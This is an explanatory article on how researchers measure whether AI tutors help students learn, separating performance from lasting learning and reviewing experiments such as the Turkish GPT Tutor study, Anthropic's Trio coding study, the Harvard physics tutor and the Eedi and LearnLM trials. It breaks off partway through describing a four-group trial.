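# Measuring whether AI tutors help students learn

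## What it means for an AI tutor to help someone learn

An AI tutor is a system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to help a person learn through dialogue. It explains, asks questions, gives hints and corrects mistakes. Some AI tutors work with a student alone and others with a teacher supervising; *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (Stanford SCALE Initiative, 2026) places them on a spectrum by how much human contact each keeps. Many students use a general chatbot instead of a specialized product. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites counts of over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, with college-age users sending nearly half of the messages and more than a quarter of those messages relating to learning. It is harder to find out whether these users learn anything, partly because "learn" can mean several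 things.

Suppose a student has eight mixture problems for homework, such as finding how much of a 10% salt solution to add to a 40% one. An AI tutor shows her how to set up each equation, and she finishes in half an hour with every answer correct. A week later, her teacher puts a mixture problem with new numbers on a quiz, and she cannot set up the equation without the AI.

### Performance and learning

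Her homework score describes her performance, meaning how well she does a task while help is available. Her quiz score is evidence of her learning, a lasting change in what she can do without help. Psychologists drew this distinction long before language models existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviewed decades of experiments in which people or animals learned without performing better, or performed better without lasting learning. In a 1930 maze study by Tolman and Honzik, one group of rats wandered for ten days without a food reward and made many errors. When food appeared on day 11, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there from the start, which showed that they had been learning the maze before their performance improved.

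Repeating the same thing over and over usually raises scores during practice, but spreading the practice out usually produces better memory later. Soderstrom and Bjork report that the conditions that produce the most errors during practice are often the ones that produce the most learning. If that holds for homework, a tutor that removes every error may also remove some of the benefit. They also found that learners tend to judge how much they have learned by how well they perform during practice, so a student's opinion of how much a tutor helped her is weak evidence.

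Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* that research on AI in education often confuses performance gains with learning. They cite a study in which undergraduates gave better feedback on classmates' work with AI assistance, but the improvement shrank when they no longer had it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that practice scores in high school mathematics can rise even while exam scores fall.

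Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) described the same gap in *Partners in Cognition*. They distinguished effects *with* a technology, which appear while a person works with a machine, from effects *of* it, which remain when the person works alone. They called what remains a "cognitive residue". They also took seriously the view that ability might belong to the person and the machine jointly. On that view, the student's eight correct answers are a real achievement of the pair, and the quiz is an artificial test because she will have an AI available for most of her life.

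Judging people by what they can do with a tool makes some sense for a professional whose output is what matters. It makes much less sense for homework. Nobody needs the answers to homework problems, and the only reason to assign them is what students retain from doing them. The claim that an AI tutor helps students learn is also about what they retain, so it has to be supported with evidence collected when they no longer have the tutor.

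### Testing without the tutor

The basic instrument is the unaided test, which students take with the AI switched off, and someone has to make sure it stays off. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) studied ALEKS, a mathematics platform that millions of students use each year. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are much harder to paste. In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. In unsupervised tests, the relative odds rose by 85%. Anyone who saw only the unsupervised scores would conclude that students had improved.

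An unaided test also has to be separated from the lesson, either in time or in the problems it uses. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention, which is keeping knowledge or skill over weeks, months or years, and transfer, which is being able to use it in situations that differ from the ones in the lesson. The student's quiz tests retention over a week and a small amount of transfer, since only the numbers are new. A question about diluting a medicine would require more transfer. Yan and colleagues give the example of a student who crams the night before a test and may do well on it but be unable to use the material later. So an unaided test five minutes after a tutoring session is better evidence of learning than a homework score, but it can still overstate how much the student learned.

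Whether a tutor helps also depends on what the student would have learned without it, which is called the counterfactual. Suppose a student would have scored 40% on a mixture quiz before her homework and scores 50% after doing it with the tutor. She has learned something, but if classmates who started at the same level and did the homework without AI now score 60%, she would have scored ten points higher without the tutor. Comparing her scores before and after the homework doesn't show this. Researchers usually run an experiment that randomly assigns some students to use the tutor, then use the other students' results to estimate what the first group would have learned without it.

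The result depends on what the comparison group does. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the company Handshake AI of tutoring for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. Its comparison students watched educational videos on unrelated subjects. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the comparison students studied the same topic with the web and a library site but no AI. Other researchers have compared AI tutors with a well-taught college physics class or with human tutors. The same tutor could look excellent compared with the videos but mediocre compared with the physics class.

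### How large an effect is

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers usually convert results to a common unit called the effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around the average.

In a hypothetical class, half the students practice with an AI tutor and half practice without one. During practice, the AI group gets 80% of problems right and the other group gets 55%. On an unaided test a week later, the AI group scores 50% and the other group scores 60%. The standard deviation is 20 percentage points for both practice and the test.

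- Effect on practice performance: (80 − 55) / 20 = +1.25 SD
- Effect on learning: (50 − 60) / 20 = −0.5 SD

The results of +1.25 SD and −0.5 SD are for the same students using the same AI tutor. If scores follow a bell curve, the first puts the average student who used the tutor at about the 89th percentile of the other group, and the second puts her at about the 31st.

Real effects on learning are usually much smaller than either. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Education Department's service for reviewing education research, translates an effect size into the expected change in percentile rank for an average student. An effect of +0.14 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. This is below the threshold for a small effect in the statistician Jacob Cohen's old convention (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large). Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education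 Interventions*, argues that the convention misleads because Cohen based it on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory studies, mostly of undergraduates. Kraft cites an average of only 0.06 SD across 141 large trials of education programs, so 0.14 SD is better than average. It is also hard to detect, because a trial that randomizes individual students needs roughly 800 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD at the usual significance level, compared with about 64 for an effect of 0.5 SD. Adjusting for an earlier test lowers those numbers, and randomizing whole classes raises them.

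Effect sizes from different studies share a unit, the standard deviation (SD), but they are not fully comparable, partly because the SD depends on how spread out the test takers' scores are. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others right after studying and 3.9 points higher a week later, so the gap shrank by nearly half. The effect in SDs fell by only a quarter, from 0.28 to 0.21, because the comparison group's scores were less spread out on the second test. The choice of test matters even more. According to Kraft, effects on narrow tests that match what a program taught are often two to four times as large as effects on broad standardized tests, which people outside the study write without reference to the program.

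Researchers also have to choose which students to count, because schools can offer a tutor but cannot make every student use it. If 40% of students use a tutor that raises their scores by 0.30 SD and does nothing for anyone else, the effect of offering it is 0.12 SD. Researchers estimate this intention-to-treat effect by comparing everyone who was offered the tutor with everyone who was not. Comparing users with non-users would give a larger estimate, but students who keep using a tutor are probably keener than those who drop it and would have learned more anyway.

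Dosage is how much a student uses a tutor, measured in minutes, sessions or problems. Schools call human tutoring "high-dosage" when students meet with a trained tutor at least three times a week for at least 30 minutes a session. *The Dosage Dilemma* (2026), a study of three ways of delivering tutoring in schools, starts from the observation that participation rarely reaches the level program designers want.

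For decades, people have expected much larger effects from tutoring than these, largely because of one article. *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984) reported that the average student with a personal tutor scored about two SDs above the average of a conventional class, ahead of 98% of its students. The evidence came from experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, in which children studied probability or cartography for 11 class periods over three weeks. *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (von Hippel, 2024) reexamined their dissertations and found that the result was genuine but did not come from tutoring alone. The tests covered only the new topic, and the tutors had special training. Tutored students who missed a cutoff on a quiz also got feedback and a second quiz, which added about an hour of instruction a week. Students who got the feedback and retesting in an ordinary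 class, with no tutor, gained about 1.1 SD, which leaves around 0.9 SD for everything else. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomized trials of human tutoring and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. On standardized tests, the effect was only 0.21 SD for US programs with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. Two SDs is therefore a poor benchmark for human or AI tutors, and an AI tutor that moved the median student to the 56th percentile would roughly match large human programs.

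### Three figures called "time"

Claims about AI tutors often include a figure involving time, such as the time a student saved on a task, the time she spent practicing, or the amount she learned per hour of study.

Time saved is the easiest measure to record and the least informative about learning. In the ALEKS data, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9%, relative to graph problems, in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Rismanchian and colleagues interpret this as lost practice, though a product team might report it as efficiency. The fall in supervised test scores supports their interpretation, but not conclusively. The times and the test answers come from separate datasets, so no one can check whether the students who rushed their homework did worse on the test. The test estimate is also based on only 6,698 answers, and the odds of a correct answer could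 plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 2% to 44%.

Time spent practicing is a form of dosage and a rough precondition for learning. A log of minutes records the same hour whether the student attempts the problems or pastes them into a chat window.

Measuring learning per hour requires an experiment that holds study time fixed and ends in an unaided test. Northcutt and colleagues gave GRE students one hour with an AI tutor. On a new test afterwards, they gained about 6 percentage points more than students who had watched videos, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. The test came straight after the tutoring, so it did not measure how much of the gain lasted. Multiplying the gain by twenty would also not predict the effect of twenty hours. Contractor and Reyes call learning per hour "learning productivity". They separate it from how long a student chooses to study, and note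 that many experiments mix the two by letting students stop when they like.

An AI tutor can raise a student's learning per hour while reducing how much she learns in total. Suppose she would gain 10 points from an hour of ordinary homework, but with the tutor she gains 6 points in half an hour and stops. Her rate rises from 10 to 12 points per hour, but she learns 4 points less. Whether she is better off depends on how she uses the half hour she saved.

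### From benchmark score to standardized test

Most developers can't wait months for a standardized test each time they change a tutor, so they use proxies, which are easy to measure and stand in for learning. These proxies can be ordered from those that are easiest to record to those that schools care about most.

| Measure | In the case of the student with the mixture problems | Why the next measure might not follow |
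|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The model earns high marks for its replies to scripted scenarios (prewritten student messages) | Real students write other things, and write back |
| Tutor behavior | The tutor offers her a hint and holds back the equation | She ignores the hint, or asks again until she gets the answer |
| Student activity | She sends a dozen messages and completes eight problems | She copies the steps |
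| Score on the next question | She solves a ninth problem right after the explanation | She imitates a solution that is still on her screen |
| Unaided test | She takes the quiz a week later | The quiz covers only mixture problems |
| Standardized test months later | She takes the state mathematics exam | End of the chain |

Each link between what a tutor does and what a student learns needs its own evidence, and good evidence for two neighboring links does not show that the two ends are related. Suppose tutor behavior correlates at 0.6 with student activity, and student activity correlates at 0.6 with unaided scores. The correlation between tutor behavior and unaided scores could still be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. It is certain to be positive only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1, which requires each to be above about 0.71 if they are equal. Correlations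 this high are uncommon in education, and even a high correlation between tutor behavior and scores would not show that changing the tutor changes the scores.

Where experiments have measured two points on a similar chain, the effect tends to be smaller at the later point. Kraft gives the example of coaching for teachers, which improved their classroom practice by 0.47 SD and their students' achievement by 0.18 SD. A tutor whose replies improve a lot on an expert's rating scale could plausibly produce little or no gain in what students know.

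The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, has a similar scheme with fewer steps. *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (Sheng Chia and Ohlenburg, 2026) lists four levels of evaluation: whether the model performs as intended, whether people keep using the product, whether it changes how they think and act, and whether it improves the final outcome. The center's earlier post, *An AI Evaluation Framework for the Development Sector*, recommends doing the less expensive levels first, because a product people do not use will seldom change anything at the later levels. That is a sound reason to collect proxies such as usage. A year-long trial is unnecessary if students abandon a tutor after a week, but it is still necessary if they use it every day, because enthusiastic use does not guarantee learning, as the student with the eight correct answers showed.

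## Experiments that take the AI away before the test

One way to separate performance from learning is to let people work with an AI, then take it away and test them within the hour or a week later. Four prominent experiments did this, with conflicting results. In a Turkish high school and among professional programmers, people who had worked with an ordinary AI assistant scored lower on the unaided test than those who had worked without one. At Harvard and at Middlebury College in Vermont, people who had used AI scored higher. All four experiments assigned people to AI at random, so the conflict can't come from keener people choosing to use it. It seems to come mostly from differences in how people used the AI and what the comparison group did instead.

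### Practice with answers on request

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper behind the published article by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty mathematics classes, with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board, students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades.

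Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes used their textbooks and notes, without devices. Some had laptops running GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but gave the model longer instructions meant to protect learning.

The textbook group earned 28% of the available marks in practice. GPT Base raised this to about 42% and GPT Tutor to about 65%, after adjustment for previous grades, teachers and a few other differences. On the exam, the textbook group and the GPT Tutor group both scored about 32%, and the GPT Base group scored about 27%. GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.48 standard deviations and lowered exam scores by 0.19.

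The published abstract reports a 17% reduction in exam scores, which is the 5.4-point gap divided by the textbook group's score. The data are consistent with a loss of anywhere from 1 to 10 points, and the simpler comparison that Bastani and colleagues registered before the experiment gives a loss of 3.5 points. They reran the analysis in several ways and found a loss each time.

The chatbot could have caused this by misleading students or by letting them skip the thinking. When the researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common request, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Students did worse in practice on the problems it tended to get wrong. If its bad reasoning had misled them, they should also have done worse on the matching exam problems, but they did not do detectably worse. Arithmetic slips also lowered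 practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, even though a student who followed the steps should have caught many of the slips.

Both patterns suggest that students were copying, as do their messages. In the fourth session, 36% of first messages to GPT Base asked for the answer and another 26% repeated the text of the problem. Models have become much better at mathematics since 2023, so the error rate is out of date, but students can copy from an accurate chatbot just as easily.

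### What the guardrails did

GPT Tutor's instructions differed from GPT Base's in two ways. For each problem, they included a correct solution and a list of common mistakes, which teachers at the school had written. They also required the model to ask for the student's own work before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution.

One 11th-grade problem asked for the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who asked GPT Base for the answer would usually get the whole solution. GPT Tutor was instructed to first ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines and, if she said that the slope was 2, to warn her that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

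Students sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem than GPT Base and spent 13% more time with it. By the fourth session, their most common first message to it was an attempted answer. Since they could not copy answers from it, they had to do at least part of each problem themselves, which is probably why the loss on the exam disappeared. The experiment added the solutions and the ban on giving answers together, so it can't show how much each contributed. GPT Base's errors had no clear effect on the exam, which suggests that the ban mattered more.

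It is harder to explain why students who more than doubled their practice scores learned no more than students with textbooks. Bastani and colleagues did not test this directly, but one plausible reason is that the textbook group was already practicing properly. These students got far fewer problems right, but they had just watched a teacher solve similar ones and had to find each step themselves. The guardrails may only have restored that kind of practice.

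The other is that hints can do part of what the exam tests. GPT Tutor could give a stuck student the next step, and it confirmed correct answers. A student could therefore get through the parallel-line problem by answering a series of small questions, without deciding what to do first, which she had to do on the exam.

The 95% range for GPT Tutor's effect on the exam is about −0.11 to +0.08 SD, so a small gain is still possible, even one as large as Kraft's average of 0.06 SD for large trials. But the exam closely matched the practice, which tends to enlarge effects, so a tutor that taught much more than a textbook should have produced a detectable gain.

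Contractor and Reyes list six experiments, including the Turkish one, that steered randomly assigned groups of learners toward different uses of the same AI. The methods included tutoring prompts, a fixed sequence of prompts, written advice and a requirement to take notes. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, students given written advice pasted in questions less often but did not score higher on the exam.

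These figures compare guided AI use with ordinary AI use, so they don't show whether guided use is better than studying without AI. In the Turkish experiment, the entire 0.18 SD gain came from undoing the harm that GPT Base caused. A company could truthfully advertise such a gain from its guardrails even if its tutor worked no better than a textbook.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied what happens when people choose how to work with AI, without guardrails that force a way of working on them. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers, all regular Python users, to build two features with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program switches between tasks while some of them wait. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution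 on request, and the other group coded by hand. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow, but encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

Anthropic, the AI company that published the research, reports that the AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the hand-coding group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the quiz, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the hand-coding group 67%, a gap of 0.74 SD. Anthropic's summary describes this as "17% lower", which could be confused with the Turkish result. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coding group's score, whereas the Turkish students lost about 5 points.

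The gap was widest on questions about debugging. During the task, the engineers without AI ran into more errors, including errors about the Trio concepts the quiz later covered, and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin suspect that running into and fixing these errors taught the engineers to debug, which would fit Soderstrom and Bjork's findings on errors during practice.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted the engineers by how they had used the assistant.

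| How the engineers used the assistant | People | Minutes on the task | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
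| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Time on the task was a very poor indicator of who had learned. Engineers who gradually handed over the coding to the assistant took 22 minutes, the same as engineers who asked only about concepts, but scored 30 points lower. The slowest group had the lowest scores. The engineers who asked about concepts scored about as well as those who coded by hand and finished around three minutes sooner, so the assistant may have saved them time without reducing how much they learned.

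However, the groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own way of working. Those who asked good questions may have been better programmers who would have done well on the quiz without any AI. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish cause. The quiz also came right after the task, so it doesn't show whether the engineers who delegated would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio.

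Other experiments have found the same gap between assisted work and later ability. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved their essays but had no detectable effect on their knowledge or their ability to transfer it. It also describes a set of 2026 trials with 1,222 participants, in which assistance raised immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 SD. The loss was concentrated among participants who asked for solutions instead of hints.

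### Replacing a lesson

In the Turkish classes, students used AI after a teacher had taught the topic. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at Harvard instead used AI to teach the topic from the start. They ran their experiment in the fall of 2023 with 194 students in an introductory physics course, and published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. According to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*, some students attended class as usual one week while the others stayed in their dorms and learned the same topic from PS2 Pal, an AI tutor that Kestin developed. The next week, the groups swapped. The lessons covered surface tension and fluid flow, and students took a brief test before and after each.

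This is a crossover design, in which everyone tries both treatments at different times. Each group is the AI group once and the comparison group once, so it matters much less if one group happens to be stronger.

*AI tutoring outperforms active learning* reports that the median score rose from 2.75 out of 6 before the lessons to 4.5 with the AI tutor and 3.5 in class, so students gained more than twice as much with the AI. The average scores after the lessons were slightly closer, at 4.4 and 3.6, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024).

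The comparison was demanding, so a win for the AI tutor is much more interesting than it would be against a dull lecture. Students in this course work on problems in groups while an instructor guides them, an approach called active learning, instead of sitting through lectures. The teaching team has refined its lessons over many years.

But the class and AI sessions differed in more than the use of AI. The students in their dorms worked alone at their own pace, while the students in class worked in groups at the instructor's pace. Miller thinks the difference in pace matters a lot, because in class the best-prepared students get bored and the least-prepared struggle to keep up. A well-written worksheet with full solutions would also let students set their own pace, but no group in the experiment used one. So the experiment shows that the AI session as a whole taught two physics topics better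 than a good class did, at least for an hour, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from talking to an AI.

The immediate test can't show how much students remembered later, and the gap in Contractor and Reyes's experiment nearly halved in a week. Liang, who works for a company that makes AI tutors, asks whether some students had PS2 Pal or another AI open during the test after the home lesson. Students took the Turkish exam in a supervised classroom with their laptops closed, so they are less likely to have had help.

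The claim that students learned in less time is even weaker. Liang reports a median of 49 minutes with the tutor against 60 minutes in class, but the 60 minutes is the assumed length of the class, including any distractions and waiting. Individual times on the AI platform ranged from 32 seconds to 211 minutes.

The AI's role probably explains more of the difference between the two experiments than the strictness of its guardrails. PS2 Pal taught new material in place of a class, while GPT Tutor helped with practice on material that a teacher had just explained. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, attributes the success of tutors like PS2 Pal to designs that guide students and avoid handing them answers. PS2 Pal's model did have instructions to keep replies short, give away one step at a time and encourage students to try first. But according to the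 instructions that Liang reproduces, it would give the answer to a student who demanded it, and GPT Tutor would not do so under any circumstances. Strictness alone therefore doesn't explain why PS2 Pal produced a gain and GPT Tutor didn't.

### Studying an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes found a gain with an ordinary chatbot that had no guardrails. They gave 211 Middlebury undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR, and to write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. One group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account already open on their computers. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. A week later, again without help, they took a ten-question test and wrote a second essay, neither of which they had been told to expect.

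The students with AI did better on both tests, and their first essays were better by 0.34 SD. Some of the essay gain came from text ChatGPT wrote, since the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose by 22 percentage points. But their second essays, which they wrote alone, were still better by 0.24 SD.

These results are encouraging but have some weak points. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, according to both the students themselves and the proctors. When Contractor and Reyes drop the students who admitted it, the immediate gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so those scores are more trustworthy, but the gains are less certain statistically. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 7% of the time.

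Middlebury students gained while Turkish students and software engineers lost, perhaps partly because the studies differed in how closely the test matched the task. GPT Base solved the same kinds of problem that were on the exam, and the coding assistant wrote the same kind of code that the quiz asked engineers to understand and repair, so people who used the AI to finish the work skipped practice for the test. At Middlebury, the tests asked about facts and mechanisms, which students can learn from a good explanation. Students could have ChatGPT write the essay, but remembering how CRISPR works doesn't require practice in essay writing.

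The students also had little reason to rush, because they could not leave early. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but those with AI spent a little less of it writing and a little more reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, asked their engineers to hurry.

The largest difference may be in how people used the AI. Contractor and Reyes had an assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sort the users into groups. Of these users, 61% used ChatGPT only for help with their own work, mostly to explain concepts, 9% only had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. By contrast, most students with GPT Base asked for answers.

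Contractor and Reyes use a simple economic model to connect these facts. In the model, a student divides effort between research and writing. She learns from both, and writing also produces the essay. An AI that explains things makes each minute of research more productive, so she learns more and has more reason to do research. An AI that writes the essay takes away part of her reward for working, so she does less of both and learns less. The effect of AI access on learning is the gain from tutoring minus the loss from delegation, so it can be positive or negative.

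The Turkish experiment fits this account fairly well. GPT Base offered both explanations and answers, and students mostly took the answers. GPT Tutor removed most of the opportunity to delegate. Under the account, it should have produced some gain, since tutoring should still help, but the researchers detected none. Perhaps its hints added little to what students could get from their notes and the examples on the board.

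Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that widespread use of AI will increase learning. In ordinary life, students can stop when the work is done, and the falling times on ALEKS suggest that many do.

### Output, time and unaided scores

The table puts the four experiments side by side. Each entry compares people who had AI with people who did not.

| Experiment | Work produced with AI | Time | Unaided score |
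|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Practice score up 48% | Same class period | Down 17% (−0.19 SD), same session |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Practice score up 127% | Same class period | No detectable change (−0.01 SD), same session |
| Shen and Tamkin | Two coding features | About 23 minutes against 25, possibly chance | 50% against 67% (−0.74 SD), same session |
| Kestin and colleagues | A lesson, with no product to grade | Median 49 minutes against an assumed 60 | Median 4.5 against 3.5 out of 6, same session |
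| Contractor and Reyes | Essay quality up 0.34 SD | About 33 minutes for both groups | Up 0.28 SD the same day and 0.21 SD a week later |

Work done with AI improved in all three comparisons where it was graded, but scores on the later test without AI fell in one, stayed flat in another and rose in the third. GPT Tutor produced the largest improvement during practice but no detectable learning on the exam. Time spent is no better as a guide to learning, since less time went with higher scores at Harvard, while slightly less time went with lower scores among the engineers.

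Better work went with better unaided scores only at Middlebury, and even there the pattern does not hold when students are separated by how they used ChatGPT. Students who used it only to do the work for them submitted the best first essays, 1.50 SD above the comparison group, but their unaided essays a week later were 0.14 SD below it. Students who used it only for support submitted first essays just 0.09 SD above the comparison group, and a week later they were 0.23 SD above it on essays and 0.24 SD above it on the test. The first group had only six or seven students, so its exact numbers mean little, but its fall of 1.64 SD in essay quality is unlikely to be due to chance.

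Judging from these experiments, finished work is a reasonable sign of learning when a student can't produce it without using the knowledge or skill that the test will measure. A student with only a textbook had to find the slope herself to solve the parallel-line problem, while a student with GPT Base could get the answer by typing a question. Faster work is a good sign only if the time saved came from something other than practice, such as waiting for the rest of a class to catch up. A developer can't tell whether either condition holds from a count of completed tasks, only from an unaided test or at least a look at what students asked the AI to do.

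### How much students think they learned

Asking students for their opinions costs less than testing them, and product teams do it constantly. Three of these experiments asked students for their opinions, and the answers were wrong in several ways.

In Turkey, students who had used GPT Base scored lower than the textbook group but did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. Students who had used GPT Tutor scored the same as the textbook group but thought they had done better. They also rated the practice session as more useful and said they would give up almost four minutes of exam time to have the AI during the exam. Soderstrom and Bjork found that learners judge their learning by how well practice goes, which would explain GPT Tutor's good ratings, since its students had by far the highest practice scores.

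At Middlebury, students who studied with AI scored 7 points higher on the test than the comparison group but did not notice the gain. The comparison group rated its knowledge at about 1.6 out of 10 before studying and 4.8 afterwards, and the students with AI gave almost the same ratings.

Contractor and Reyes then asked students how much AI had changed their scores on the second test, or would have changed them. On average, students who had studied without AI thought it would have added 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect of 3.9. Students who had studied with AI guessed 3.0 points, which is close to the actual effect. But an average can be accurate even when individual guesses are far off, and these students had just taken a test without AI, which gave them more feedback than a chat session would. Both groups also underestimated their own scores, guessing about 37% when the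 true average was 51%.

Students may not describe their AI use accurately either. Among the Middlebury students with AI access, 17% said they had used it to draft text, but the logs showed that 29% had. The survey alone would have missed much of this drafting, which seems to be the most harmful use.

The Harvard students felt more engaged and motivated with the AI tutor, and they also learned more. But earlier work by some of the same physicists is a reason to treat the survey results with caution. In 2019, Louis Deslauriers, Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared active learning with polished lectures. Students learned more from active learning but felt that they had learned less. They seem to mistake the discomfort of working through problems for a lack of progress. The later experiment compared the AI tutor with an active-learning class, so some of the tutor's advantage in the surveys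 may come from students' tendency to underrate that kind of teaching.

Professionals make similar mistakes about time. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Surveys can measure whether students like a tutor and expect to use it again, but in these experiments they were a poor guide to whether students had learned.

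## Classroom tutoring trials: the next question and the standardized test

The experiments with Turkish students, software engineers and undergraduates lasted four sessions at most, and their tests covered the material people had just worked on. Trials in ordinary school lessons can run for a whole term, so researchers can measure how the same tutoring affects performance on the next question, the next topic and a standardized test.

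The most informative pair of trials comes from Google DeepMind and Eedi, a London company that runs a mathematics platform for schools. In both trials, students got help automatically after a wrong answer on the platform. *One Click Away*, a two-year experiment that gave students in 18 Tennessee middle schools an AI tutor to use during daily remedial sessions, relied on students asking for help.

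### Hints, human tutors and a supervised AI

Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and the company has matched every wrong answer to a particular misconception. For example, a student who loses a minus sign when evaluating 2r² − 4r at r = −2 gets 0 instead of 16. So before the conversation begins, the platform can show a tutor, human or AI, what probably went wrong.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint when they got the first question on a topic wrong, and the other 74 to receive a text chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random between an expert human tutor working alone and LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching. A human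 tutor read every LearnLM message before the student saw it, and could approve, edit or replace it.

Students saw the same chat window in both cases. They knew that their tutors might have help from AI, but the model had instructions not to reveal that it was a bot. This keeps students' opinions of AI from affecting the comparison with human tutors. In ordinary use, students know when they are talking to a machine, and they may try less hard or feel less embarrassed about their mistakes.

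The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, usually to remove an emoji. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The most common reason for an edit was pacing (44% of edits), because LearnLM often kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor described the typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

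The approval rate is a kind of expert rating. Experienced teachers approved about three quarters of the messages, which is reassuring about safety but is not evidence of learning. The trial also tested LearnLM with a person fixing its mistakes in tone and timing, so it might have done worse alone, especially with impatient students.

The researchers measured learning with the platform's own questions. The last column of the table shows how often a student would succeed by guessing.

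| What the student had to do after the help | Hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry the question they had got wrong | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Get at least one question on the topic right, in up to three tries | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| Get the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

The 93% is weaker evidence of learning because these students had just discussed the same question with a tutor. The second measure is also lenient, since students who guess will succeed two times out of three. The question on the next topic is the best evidence of learning, because it is new and students answer it before getting help. It is still limited evidence, because it comes soon after the tutoring and each topic builds on the one before.

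Most of tutoring's advantage over hints on the retried question was gone by the next topic. The lead fell from 26 percentage points to 4.5 for human tutors and from 28 points to 10 for the supervised AI.

The supervised AI's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic attracted the most attention. Its 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The LearnLM Team put the probability that the AI was really better at 93.6%, which is encouraging for a small trial but does not rule out that there was no difference. Eedi similarly called the findings "signposts, not conclusions" in its launch post for the next trial, *Launched*.

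The design could not show what either kind of tutoring does over a term, because each tutored student got both. The human tutors also said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts, which may have improved their own sessions and narrowed the difference between the two. The LearnLM Team recommended a longer trial that would keep each student on one kind of support and finish with an outside test, and Eedi and Google DeepMind ran one in 2026.

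### Ten weeks and a standardized test

Brazão (2026), in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, registered the plan for the new trial before the tutoring began. It had four groups, and each student stayed in one of them throughout:

- Static content, meaning practice questions and recorded videos, which is what Eedi normally provides after a wrong answer.
- A chat with an expert human tutor.
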